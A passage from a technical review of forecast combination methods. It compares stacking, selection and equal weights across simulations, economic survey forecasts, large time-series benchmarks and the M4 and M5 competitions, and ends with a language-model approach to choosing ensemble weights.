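| 2 | 0.324 | 0.300 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 0.324 | 0.320 | 0.863 |

Ideal shrinkage lowers the error by 24 percent when the signal is weakest and by about 1 percent when it is strongest.

Chen and colleagues did not test equal weights, which would have done badly here because most of the 50 models include many irrelevant predictors. Equal weights are harder to beat when all the forecasters in the pool are reasonably accurate.

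### Pools of different learners

Van der Laan and colleagues combined five or six learners of different kinds, using unrestricted weights. The learners were linear methods, random forests (averages of many randomised trees), splines (curves joined from simple pieces) and a method that searches for useful polynomial terms.

They tested the simulated forecasts on 5,000 or 10,000 new cases. For the two real datasets, they ran ten-fold cross-validation on the entire procedure, including fitting the weights. The table gives mean squared errors relative to ordinary least squares, and the best learner is the one that did best on the test data.

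| Data | Cases for fitting | Best learner | Its error | Stacker's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with yes-or-no predictors | 500 | Polynomial search | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Simulation with products and squares | 200 | Polynomial search | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Simulation with bent lines | 200 | Splines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Simulation with thresholds | 200 | Random forest | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Simulation with mixed curves | 200 | Splines | 0.17 | 0.16 |
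| Diabetes | About 400 | Polynomial search | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| HIV drug resistance | About 670 | Least squares | 1.00 | 0.87 |

To two decimal places, the stacker was never worse than the best learner, which nobody could have identified in advance. But each simulation used only one training sample, so small differences, such as 0.20 against 0.22, might disappear or reverse with another sample.

Stacking helped most in the simulation with products and squares, where it cut error by nearly half compared with the best learner. A likely reason is that the learners captured different parts of a function that none of them fitted well. A weak signal can't explain the gain, because noise made up less than 1 percent of the outcome's variance.

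Convex weights might not have achieved the same gain, because the stacker gave weights of −0.73 to least squares, −0.92 to another linear method, and 1.06 to the random forest. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are often unstable but do not report results for convex ones.

They also pooled the squared errors from the four simulations that used 200 training cases. The stacker's relative error was 0.19, half the 0.38 of splines, the best single learner overall. However, this comparison favours stacking, because an analyst who used selection could choose a different learner for each problem. If each simulation counts equally, the average relative error is 0.41 for splines, 0.34 for the best learner in each simulation and 0.27 for the stacker. By this measure, about half of the stacker's advantage over splines could have come from choosing the best learner for each simulation.

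The task on the HIV data was to predict a virus's resistance to the drug nelfinavir from its mutations. The stacker gave least squares a weight of 0.55, the random forest 0.51, and the other four learners small weights. An equal-weight average of least squares and the random forest might have done about as well, but an equal-weight average of all six would have included three learners with errors more than 50 percent above that of least squares.

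### Tests that include equal weights

Smyth and Wolpert (1998), in *An Evaluation of Linearly Combining Density Estimators via Stacking*, compared convex stacking with selection and equal weights. They combined probability densities and chose the weights by the log score on held-out data, the criterion Yao and colleagues later used for Bayesian models. The pool contained three Gaussian mixtures, with two, four and eight components, and three kernel density estimates, which add up small triangular bumps placed over each training point.

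They split each of four real datasets at random into training and test data 50 times. The table gives the average total log score on the test data, relative to that of a single Gaussian distribution. Higher scores are better.

| Data | Test points | Selection | Best single model on the test data | Equal weights | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 30 | 27.8 | 30.4 | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| Iris flowers | 30 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 22.5 |
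| Vowel sounds | 100 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 40.2 | 55.8 |
| Stars and galaxies | 100 | 678.9 | 721.6 | 789.1 | 888.9 |

Stacking scored highest on all four datasets, beating even the single model that did best on the test data. On the vowel data, it scored 15.6 higher than equal weights, which means that it gave a typical test point a density about 17 percent higher. Its density was only about 2 percent higher than that of selection. On the stars and galaxies, its density at a typical test point was 2.7 times that of equal weights and 8 times that of selection.

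Equal weights did better than selection on two datasets, tied on one and did much worse on the vowel data. There, stacking put most of its weight on the mixture of eight Gaussians, because the data had more structure than the simpler models could represent.

Smyth and Wolpert report that stacking's advantages over both selection and equal weights were highly significant, but acknowledge that their test was not strictly applicable. The 50 splits reused the same data, so the results from different splits were not independent.

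Selection is risky under the log score because a triangular kernel estimate gives zero density to any point far enough from the training data, and a single such point in the test set makes the total score minus infinity. In a separate simulation, this happened to selection at five of the sample sizes. Stacking and equal weights are much safer because the Gaussian mixtures in the pool give every point positive density.

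Smyth and Wolpert also used that simulation to test whether combining still helps when the pool contains the correct type of model. They generated data from a mixture of four Gaussians, with 30 to 200 training points and 20 repetitions at each size. Stacking roughly matched or slightly beat the best single model on the test data, and it clearly beat equal weights at every size. Always using a mixture of four Gaussians worked poorly in small samples because its many parameters were hard to estimate. Even with 200 points, stacking gave that model less than half the weight and gave more to a simpler mixture of two. Absolute and squared errors in the density, which cannot become infinite in this way, gave much the same ranking.

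In a final set of experiments, Smyth and Wolpert used pools of only Gaussian mixtures and gradually added more complex ones, up to 16 components. On the diabetes and iris data, stacking overfitted slightly once the pool included mixtures with more than six components, but it still did better than the alternatives. On the vowel data, stacking only tied with selection, and the single model that did best on the test data beat both. On the diabetes data, equal weights did worse than stacking but better than selection and the single model that did best on the test data.

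## Why equal weights often match fitted ones

Smyth and Wolpert found that stacking beat equal weights on all four of their datasets. But economists who combine forecasts of growth or unemployment have often found that equal weights do as well as weights fitted to past errors, or better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because equal weights are among those the fitting method can produce, so the best possible weights cannot do worse than equal ones.

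### The evidence from economic forecasts

Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven developed countries with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. They had up to 73 predictors per country, and each base forecaster added one predictor to a model of past growth. These forecasts were unstable over time and across countries. On average they did worse than an autoregression, which uses only past growth, but combinations of them often did better than it. The most successful combinations, including the mean, responded least to the forecasters' recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stationary environment.

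Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested trimmed means, principal components, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Only a few of these methods beat the equal-weight average for growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, note that the improvement became much less clear when the test period included the financial crisis.

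Other work on the same survey is more favourable to fitted weights. Convex weights beat equal weights in the short test by Radchenko and colleagues, and Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone report in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that optimal weights are workable with many forecasters if they are positive and sum to one. Weights that are too loosely constrained therefore explain some of the puzzle. They can't explain all of it, because weights based on past performance are usually non-negative too.

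### How many observations it takes to break even

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5. By Bates and Granger's formula, the optimal weights are about 0.59 and 0.41, which give an error variance of 0.818. Equal weights give 0.828, so even someone who knew the optimal weights would reduce the error variance by only 1.2 percent.

An analyst who has to estimate the weights may lose more than that. In this example, the difference between the two errors has variance D = 1 + 1.21 − 1.10 = 1.11. The variance of the combination is a parabola in the weight, so moving the weight a distance h from the optimum adds h²D. Equal weights are 0.095 from the optimum, which adds 0.01. An estimated weight ŵ differs from the optimum by its estimation error, which adds var(ŵ) × D on average.

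The estimated weight is the slope in a regression of the second forecast's error on the difference between the two errors. With T independent pairs of errors, its variance is approximately

var(ŵ) ≈ V* / (T × D)

where V* is the variance of the optimal combination. D cancels, so the cost of estimating the weight is V*/T, or 0.82/T. This equals the gain of 0.01 when T is about 82. Fitting the weight pays only with a longer record, which means nearly seven years of monthly data or more than twenty years of quarterly data.

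For any two unbiased forecasts, the break-even number of observations is

T = 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)²

The table shows the result when the better forecast has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the worse forecast | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 420 | 315 | 151 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 82 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 22 | 11 |

Whether fitting the weights is worthwhile depends most on how much the two forecasts differ in accuracy. If one forecast's typical error is 20 percent larger than the other's, a short record is enough to justify fitting, but if it is only 5 percent larger, hardly any economic series is long enough. A higher correlation between the forecasts' errors makes fitting worthwhile with a shorter record, because it moves the optimal weights further from one half.

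Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, shows that estimating the weights for M forecasts, constrained only to sum to one, raises the mean squared forecast error by a fraction of roughly (M − 1)/T, where T is the number of periods used to fit them. For thirty forecasters and 60 quarters, the increase is 48 percent. It is far smaller when one set of weights is fitted to thousands of held-out forecasts, which may be why some large benchmarks seem to contradict the finding that equal weights often match fitted ones.

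The calculation also assumes no drift. With drift, a longer record doesn't necessarily help. Qian and colleagues cite work by Hendry and Clements in which misspecified models and sudden breaks made equal weights better than estimated optimal ones. This explanation fits Stock and Watson's unstable forecasts better than estimation error alone.

### Ignoring the correlations

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a finite sample. They support this with a small simulation and a reexamination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They also endorse the popular advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights, so that each forecast gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its mean squared error.

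In the two-forecast example, this rule gives the better forecast a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.59, which achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. If the errors are normal, the rule's estimated weight has a quarter of the sampling variance of the estimated optimal weight. The table shows the approximate error variance of each combination, including the variance added by estimating the weights.

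| Observations | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring the correlation | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| 40 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| 82 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.818 |

Ignoring the correlation reduces the break-even point from 82 observations to about 28. The full formula outperforms this simplified version only after about 250 observations.

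Claeskens and colleagues generalize this argument by treating the weights as random from the start. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the error variance rises by var(ŵ) × D, as above. If it is not, the combination can also be biased even though neither forecast is. This bias equals the covariance between the weight and the difference between the forecasts. It was negligible in their simulations, so nearly all the added error came from the extra variance.

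Those simulations follow Smith and Wallis's design. Each value in the series depends on the previous two. One forecast uses the latest value, and the other uses the value before that. The analyst estimates the weight from 30 observations. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3 to 4 percent compared with equal weights, close to the rough formula's prediction of 1/30, or 3.3 percent.

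Claeskens and colleagues also ran 13 versions in which the forecasts could differ in accuracy. The estimated optimal weights beat equal weights in five versions, tied in one and lost in seven. The weights that ignored the correlation beat equal weights in ten versions and were at most 0.5 percent worse in the other three. In the most favourable version, the two methods reduced the error variance by 16 and 14 percent respectively. The advice to ignore correlations therefore works well for two forecasts and a short record. It can do badly in a pool with many near-duplicates, because each copy gets a full share of the weight.

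### How much optimal weights could gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is small. Elliott bounds this gain for forecasts with equal error variances when no correlation or optimal weight is negative. With two forecasts, there is no gain. With three, equal weights raise the error variance by at most 11 percent over optimal weights, and with four by at most 25 percent.

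In the worst case for three forecasts, the first two errors are uncorrelated and the third has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If each forecast has an error variance of 1, the optimal weights are one half, one half and zero, which give a combined variance of 0.50. Equal weights give 0.56, which is 11 percent higher. If the first two errors are also correlated and the third forecast still has an optimal weight of zero, the difference falls to 4.8 percent at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.2 percent at 0.8. If estimating the weights from T observations raises the error variance by a fraction 2/T, fitted weights need 18, 42 and 162 observations respectively to match equal weights.

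Professional forecasters are usually closer to the last of these cases. Elliott examined forecasts of American output since 1980 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which is similar to the European survey. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. The forecasters' error variances were also similar. He then formed 9,015 groups of three, fitted weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. Equal weights did better than fitted ones in 64 percent of the groups. Many groups share forecasters and quarters, so this is much weaker evidence than 9,015 independent tests would be.

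The possible gain from optimal weights grows with the size of the pool. Suppose ten equally accurate forecasts include four with uncorrelated errors and six that are identical. In Elliott's worst arrangement of this kind, equal weights produce more than double the error variance of optimal weights. He considers such cases unlikely, which seems right for a panel of economists, but a machine-learning pool with six versions of one neural network and four unrelated models would come closer to this arrangement.

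### Matching the best forecaster or beating it

Qian and colleagues object that this literature treats two different problems as one. In the first, which they call combining for adaptation, one forecaster is about as good as any combination, and the analyst only needs to find out which one. In the second, which they call combining for improvement, the forecasters have different information or different faults, so a combination can beat them all.

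As in the aggregation theory for independent data, trying to match the best combination (improvement) can add more error than trying to match the best single forecaster (adaptation). Qian and colleagues cite bounds on this added error for K forecasters and T periods that assume neither unbiased forecasts nor stationary errors. Leaving out constants, the bound is still (log K)/T for matching the best forecaster, but it is K log(1 + T/K)/T for matching the best convex combination when T exceeds K². With five forecasters and 60 periods, these are 0.03 and 0.21. An analyst who pursues improvement when only adaptation is possible accepts a bound about eight times as large with no gain in return, and may well do worse than the equal-weight average.

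They also dispute the claim that equal weights are robust. In one of their examples, the outcome is a predictable signal plus noise. One forecaster regresses the outcome on the right predictor, and the other always forecasts the historical average. The equal-weight average of the two misses half of the signal, no matter how much data there is. If the signal and the noise have the same variance, the average's mean squared error is 25 percent higher than the better forecaster's. If the signal's variance is only 4 percent of the noise's, the difference is 1 percent. Equal weights therefore lose little accuracy when predictors are weak, as most predictors of economic growth are.

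Screening has a similar effect. Researchers usually discard poor models before they combine the rest, and professional forecasters presumably do the same before they answer a survey. If they instead added to the earlier pair a third forecast, with an error standard deviation of 3 and no correlation with the others, the variance with equal weights would rise from 0.83 to 1.37. With optimal weights it would fall to 0.75, because even a poor forecast contains some independent information. A few observations would then be enough to justify fitting the weights.

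This contradicts the general advice to use equal weights whenever the record is short, but it is compatible with Elliott's bounds, which assume equal variances and so apply to a pool that someone has already screened. Qian and colleagues add that publication bias may exaggerate the puzzle, since researchers tend not to emphasise the equal-weight average when it does badly.

### Why tests rarely find a difference

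Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that fitted weights may be better even when the usual tests find no difference. In one simulation, the true optimal weight was 0.25 and the benchmark was equal weights. They used half of each sample for fitting and half for testing. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the advantage of fitted weights less than half the time.

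In the two-forecast example, the optimal and equal-weight combinations have nearly the same error each day, but the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.18, against an average of 0.01. Even if the analyst knew the optimal weights and the errors were independent over time, they would need about 1,270 test observations for an even chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level. This is about fifteen times the break-even number of 82, and the ratio is nearly the same whenever the optimal weights are close to equal. Between 82 and 1,270 observations, fitting the weights helps on average, but a test will probably not detect the improvement.

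The standard test also uses the wrong distribution. Near the optimum, a small change in the weights has almost no effect on the expected loss. When the two combinations are equally accurate, the test statistic therefore follows a type of chi-squared distribution instead of the normal distribution that researchers assume. In the simulations, the test almost never wrongly rejected equal accuracy, although it was set to do so 5 percent of the time.

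Frazier and colleagues present their result as a rigorous version of Smith and Wallis's remark that the difference has no practical significance. But weak tests and estimation error would lead to different outcomes. If weak tests were the only problem, fitted weights would still tend to do slightly better than equal weights, though not significantly. Estimation error makes them do worse, as they did in 64 percent of Elliott's groups, which suggests that estimation error is the explanation for short survey records. Weak tests are a better explanation for records of several hundred observations, where estimation error is small.

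Their remedy is to estimate the weights and the base models' parameters together. They report that this removed the puzzle in a study of daily S&P 500 returns. The method needs access to the models themselves, so it cannot work with survey forecasts, and it would require a lot of computation for a pool of neural networks.

### Shrinking the weights toward equality

An analyst does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. Diebold and Pauly proposed mixing the two in 1990:

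w = λ/M + (1 − λ)ŵ

With λ = 0 the analyst uses the fitted weights, and with λ = 1 the equal ones. Write G for the extra variance from equal weights and C for the extra variance from estimation. For two forecasts, the mixture has an extra variance of about

λ²G + (1 − λ)²C

which is lowest at λ = C/(G + C), where it equals GC/(G + C). This is always below both G and C. In the two-forecast example with 40 observations, G is 0.010 and C is 0.020, so the best λ is 0.67 and the extra variance is 0.007. At the break-even point of 82 observations, the best λ is one half and shrinkage halves the loss. In practice the analyst has to estimate λ too, which uses up some of this advantage.

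Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, fit the weights on one period and choose λ on the next. They forecast the return on American shares above that of Treasury bills, using 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. At a one-month horizon, their method's squared error was up to 5.4 percent lower than that of the historical average return, depending on how they split the sample. Fitted weights or equal weights alone could do worse than the historical average. At three and six months, no method was consistently best. At one and two years, a version of optimal weights that corrects for bias and favours recent data did better. With data through 2024, their method still did best at one month, but the gains were smaller.

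Feng and colleagues also propose a way to tell when equal weights are enough. Equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, meaning that each forecaster's error has the same covariance with the error of the average. In the two-forecast example the row sums are 1.55 and 1.76, so the second forecast should get less weight. Elliott proved this result in 2011, although Feng and colleagues, who call the condition the "Golden Criterion", say that earlier literature missed it.

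The condition helps explain the puzzle but is less useful as a test on a short record, where the estimated row sums will differ by chance. Feng and colleagues found that λ was often close to one at short horizons, and they take this as confirmation that real data can come close to meeting the condition. But by the formula above, λ is also close to one when the fitted weights are very noisy, whatever the true covariances are. Their comparison of the matrix's largest eigenvalue with its average row sum is more direct evidence, since the two should be equal when the condition holds and all the correlations are positive.

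Elliott's remedy is to average the forecasts in every subset of two or more and keep the subset whose average had the lowest past error. This allows large departures from equal weights without estimating any weight directly. The table shows how often each of the three methods was the best or the worst in his groups of American forecasters.

| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal weights | 28% | 59% |
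| Equal weights | 45% | 29% |
| Best subset average | 27% | 12% |

The subset method is the safest of the three, but equal weights still win most often.

### Adding the average to the candidates

Qian and colleagues treat the equal-weight average as a candidate forecast. Their method first builds several combinations, some for adaptation and some for improvement, and then combines these with the average in a second stage. The second stage is designed only to match its best candidate, so the error it adds grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They report that this avoids a large loss of accuracy from estimation error and largely solves the puzzle.

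The approach protects against large losses better than it captures small gains. With three candidates and 60 observations, log K/T is 0.018, more than the 0.01 at stake in the two-forecast example. The approach also needs this kind of second stage, because an ordinary convex stacker can already give every forecaster the same weight, so adding the average to it changes nothing.

### Using current forecasts and recent errors

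Two other papers from 2026 use information that ordinary stacking ignores. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, let the weights depend on the forecasts for the period ahead as well as on past accuracy. In its simplest form, their method chooses convex weights to minimise

Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − c)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where c is the centre of the current forecasts and the sᵢ are prior weights, which can reflect past performance. The first term reduces the weight on a forecast far from the others, and the second pulls the weights back toward the prior ones.

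Suppose three models forecast demand of 100, 102 and 110 megawatts. If c is their mean of 104, the prior weights are equal and λ is 20, then the models' weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and the combined forecast is 103. If the third model has the best record and gets a prior weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, its weight rises to 0.32 and the combined forecast to 104.

Su and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks at the same rate as that of the equal-weight average as the number of forecasters grows. The extra flexibility therefore does little harm in large pools, but the proof doesn't show that it helps. The proof also treats the forecasts as independent draws around a common mean, although real forecasters share information. The evidence of improvement comes from Walmart sales and the American survey, where the method outperformed the benchmarks. It did consistently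 well when current forecasts and past performance had similar influence.

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, keep the equal weights and correct the combined forecast. They reuse Bates and Granger's example of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had 150. But the average tended to miss in the same direction for several months in a row, with a correlation of about 0.54 between successive errors. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast reduces the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than combining gave.

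On the American survey from 1969 to 2025, leaving out 2020 to 2022, the same correction reduced the root mean squared error by about 15 percent for output, unemployment and industrial production, but made no difference for consumer prices. With the pandemic years included, it increased the error for unemployment by 16 percent, because it carried huge one-off misses into the next quarter.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the outcome for the current quarter is not yet available when the forecasters answer the survey, so nobody can calculate the latest error. Liu and Vasnev tried using the survey's own estimate for the current quarter instead. Even with the best correction factor for each series, this reduced the error by 5 percent for unemployment and had almost no effect on the other three. Using only published outcomes, the best reduction was 1 percent for unemployment and essentially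 zero for the others. They also report that the correction makes poorly performing optimal weights competitive, but this also requires the previous error.

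## Benchmarks across many forecasting datasets

Most of the evidence for the forecast combination puzzle comes from economic series with short records. But in large datasets, one set of weights can serve thousands of series. Bosch and colleagues tested stacking in this setting on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations in total. The data include electricity use, road traffic, retail sales, disease reports and economic indicators.

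Bosch and colleagues trained the same 11 base forecasters on every dataset, all with default settings: three statistical methods, five neural networks, two boosted-tree methods, and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt. They then combined the forecasts in 33 ways, fitting the weights on five rolling windows, and tested the results on the last stretch of each series.

The baseline is the median of the 11 forecasts. The table gives each method's error divided by the baseline's, averaged over the 50 datasets with a geometric mean. Each probability forecast consists of nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 percent.

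| Method | Versions tested | Error, probability forecasts | Error, point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or mean | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Selection | 1 | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights from each model's own error | 3 | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble selection | 3 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacker | 18 | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 4 | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Selection of one stacker | 1 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
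| Multi-layer stacking | 1 | 0.945 | 0.954 |

Each row shows the version with the best average rank in its group. The best linear stacker's error was 5.3 percent lower than the median's for probability forecasts and 2.5 percent lower for point forecasts. The nonlinear stackers, which feed the base forecasts into boosted trees or a neural network, did slightly worse than the median on average.

### How the convex stackers did

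Nine of the 18 linear stackers have convex weights. The other nine require non-negative weights but let their sum differ from one. In each task, the best linear stacker had convex weights.

For probability forecasts, the best convex stacker had a lower error than the median on 38 datasets, a higher error on 11 and the same error on one. It also beat selection on 36 datasets. The equal-weight mean, which is in the same group as the median, had a worse average rank than the median in both tasks, so using it as the baseline would probably not have made equal weights look better.

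The convex stacker's error was 32 percent below the median's on hourly taxi trips but 46 percent above it on GEF17, a dataset of eight electricity-load series. Selection's error on GEF17 was more than two and a half times the median's.

Weights calculated only from each model's own validation error, without the correlations between models' errors, achieved about 70 percent of the convex stacker's gain for probability forecasts and a little under half for point forecasts. This fits the advice from the puzzle literature to ignore those correlations, although the records here were long enough to make estimating them worthwhile.

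### What multi-layer stacking adds

Different stackers did best on different datasets, so Bosch and colleagues added a third layer on top of the base forecasters and the stackers. This layer uses greedy ensemble selection to combine 14 stackers: the median, one greedy ensemble, nine linear stackers and three nonlinear ones. Bosch and colleagues chose this list before running any experiments.

If all the stackers below a third layer use fixed convex weights, the third layer can't produce any combination that a single convex stacker couldn't. Suppose one stacker gives two forecasters weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting the two stackers equally gives the forecasters weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which a single stacker could have chosen. The third layer can still reduce noise in the weights by averaging them. It can also use nonlinear stackers on the datasets where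 they work well, and mix stackers that share weights across series with others that don't.

For probability forecasts, multi-layer stacking beat the convex stacker on 31 datasets and lost on 18, but its average error was almost the same (0.945 versus 0.947) because it occasionally failed badly. On ten-minute solar power data, its error was 2.16 times the median's, compared with 1.16 times for the convex stacker. Without that dataset, the averages would be about 0.929 for multi-layer stacking and 0.943 for the convex stacker.

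The solar result also shows how the method fails. The best nonlinear stacker had 2.95 times the median's error on the test data. The third layer had only one validation window for comparing the stackers, and a stacker can do well on one window by luck. Choosing a single stacker on that window led to the same error, so combining the stackers reduced the extra error but did not eliminate it. Bosch and colleagues suggest giving the third layer more validation data.

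AutoGluon's documentation page *Forecasting Time Series* describes how to use multi-layer stacking. In its example, the second layer trains on three windows and the third on the next two. The package's default is still a single greedy ensemble. In the benchmark, multi-layer stacking typically took 12 minutes per dataset, compared with 11 seconds for the convex stacker. Training the base forecasters on all five windows took over an hour, so the third layer was a modest part of the total time.

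Reducing the number of windows saves more time, and with only two windows, multi-layer stacking still ranked first and the linear stacker second. Outside forecasting, *PSEO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tuned the settings of multi-layer stacking automatically and got the best average rank among 16 methods on 80 public datasets.

### Does the benchmark contradict the puzzle?

Bosch and colleagues present their results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle. The results show that equal weights are not always hard to beat, but the explanations for the puzzle already imply that fitted weights should do well under these conditions.

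Weights shared across series can be estimated with little error. The monthly data from the M4 forecasting competition contain 32,436 series, and five 18-month windows per series provide about 2.9 million held-out outcomes for estimating 11 weights. The dataset with the fewest held-out outcomes has 960. By Elliott's formula, estimating 11 weights that sum to one from 960 independent outcomes raises the squared error by about 1 percent, far less than in a short survey record.

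These outcomes are not independent, however, so a dataset can provide less evidence than its size suggests. GEF17 has 1,920 held-out outcomes, but they come from eight related series over the same ten days, and an unusual week would affect nearly all of them. The convex stacker lost to the median on four of the ten datasets with 30 or fewer series, and on seven of the other 40. We would expect this difference if small datasets make the weights less reliable, but with so few small datasets it could also be chance.

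The forecasters also differed much more in accuracy than a panel of economists does. The pool ranged from a rule that repeats the last season's values to a large pretrained model, and nobody screened out the weak members. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five best forecasters, the linear stacker's advantage over the median fell from 5.3 to 2.2 percent for probability forecasts. Multi-layer stacking kept its advantage of about 5 percent. Selection could no longer choose Chronos-Bolt, and its error went from matching the median's to being 5.8 percent higher.

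The overlap between Chronos-Bolt's training data and the validation windows, discussed earlier, cannot explain stacking's whole advantage over the median. Stacking still won in this experiment's reduced pool, which contains no pretrained model. Leakage may still have affected the size of the gains in the full pool.

### How far to trust the rankings

Choosing the best version in each group by its test results favours the groups with more versions. Suppose all the versions were equally good and their average errors varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of 18 would then look about 0.9 points better than it was, and the best of three about 0.4 points better. This half-point difference is as large as the linear stackers' lead over greedy selection for probability forecasts. The distortion is probably smaller than this, because all the stackers use the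 same base forecasts and their results are closely correlated. It is unlikely to explain a lead of 5.3 points over the median. Multi-layer stacking had only one version, so this selection doesn't improve its result.

Bosch and colleagues ran every model with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results would vary if they retrained the neural networks. Each series also has only one test window, which covers just two days for many of the hourly datasets. The result for any one dataset is therefore uncertain. Averaging over 50 datasets helps, but the datasets are not all independent, since six come from one collection of building energy data and five from the M4 competition.

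### Combinations in the M4 and M5 competitions

Entrants in forecasting competitions choose their weights without knowing the test outcomes. But they also choose their own base forecasters, so a good result may have little to do with the weights.

Entrants in the 2018 M4 competition forecast 100,000 time series. Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging). They described each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and trained boosted trees to turn the features into convex weights on nine standard forecasting methods. To train the trees, they held back the end of each series and measured how well each method forecast it. The trees could then give a new series its own weights without the methods first being tested on that series.

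FFORMA is similar to stacking, but it minimizes the weighted average of the methods' individual errors instead of the error of the combined forecast. Like exponential weighting, it therefore does not account for errors that cancel when the forecasts are combined.

On the competition's overall measure, where a simple seasonal benchmark scores 1 and lower is better, FFORMA scored 0.838. Petropoulos and Svetunkov came sixth with 0.848, using the median of four standard statistical models. This very simple combination came within about 1 percent of FFORMA, which had learned its weights from 100,000 series. The two entries used different pools of models, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

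The M5 competition of 2020 used daily Walmart sales of 30,490 product and store combinations. The winner averaged boosted-tree models with equal weights. Some models were trained on a whole store's data, and others on one category or department within a store. They all used the same algorithm and were probably similar in accuracy, which is when equal weights lose the least accuracy relative to fitted weights.

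Yang, Cao and Liu (2025), in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling*, applied the same idea to neural and pretrained forecasters on the M5 data. They trained separate models at the three levels and averaged their forecasts with equal weights. This reduced the competition's error measure by 6 percent for DeepAR and 11 percent for PatchTST, both neural networks. Part of the gain may come from training on more uniform data rather than from averaging. They chose equal weights for simplicity, so their experiments do not show whether fitted weights would have done better.

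### Weights set by a language model

A single set of weights for a whole dataset can't adapt when one model is better for smooth series and another for volatile ones. *REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose convex weights separately for each forecast.

The language model is small, with 1.7 billion parameters. Its input describes the recent history of the series in words and rounded numbers, including its trend, seasonality, noise and outliers. It also describes the base forecasters and gives the average of the weights that would have been best for the three most similar histories in the training data. The model writes out its reasoning and then a list of percentages.

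Zhang and colleagues trained it in two stages. They first calculated the best convex weights for each training example in hindsight, with the same quadratic program that stacking uses, and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and gets a higher reward for a lower forecast error. If an answer's squared error exceeds that of the best weights by δ, the main part of the reward is

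1/(1 + 20δ)

An excess of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.83, and an excess of 0.05 gives 0.5. The reward cannot fall below zero, so one very bad answer does not hide the differences between the good ones.

The benchmarks test the method on eight datasets with two pools of four base forecasters. One pool contained pretrained models, and the other contained small neural networks, the worst of which had about eight times the average squared error of the best. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over the eight datasets.

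| Method | Pretrained forecasters | Small forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster on average | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights | 0.190 | 0.317 |
| Convex weights fitted on training data | 0.161 | 0.135 |
| Convex weights fitted on validation data | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Best general-purpose language model | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| REATS | 0.138 | 0.108 |

The rows for fitted convex weights use one set of weights per dataset. Fitting the weights on validation data is a simple form of stacking, and it gave 16 percent less error than equal weights in the pretrained pool and 52 percent less in the uneven pool. Even in the pretrained pool, most of the gain came from three datasets on which one forecaster, MOMENT, did very badly. On two other datasets, fitted weights reduced the error by less than 2 percent, and on exchange rates they did slightly worse than equal weights.

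In the uneven pool, weights fitted on the training data did better than weights fitted on the validation data, even though the small networks had been trained on that training data. This seems to contradict the usual reason for fitting weights on held-out forecasts. A plausible explanation is that the training period was seven times as long as the validation period, and the differences between the networks were too large to be obscured by overfitting.

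General-purpose language models without special training did about as well as validation-fitted weights on the pool of pretrained forecasters, but worse on the uneven pool of small forecasters. REATS had the lowest average error on both pools, beating validation-fitted weights by 13 percent on the pretrained pool and 29 percent on the small one.

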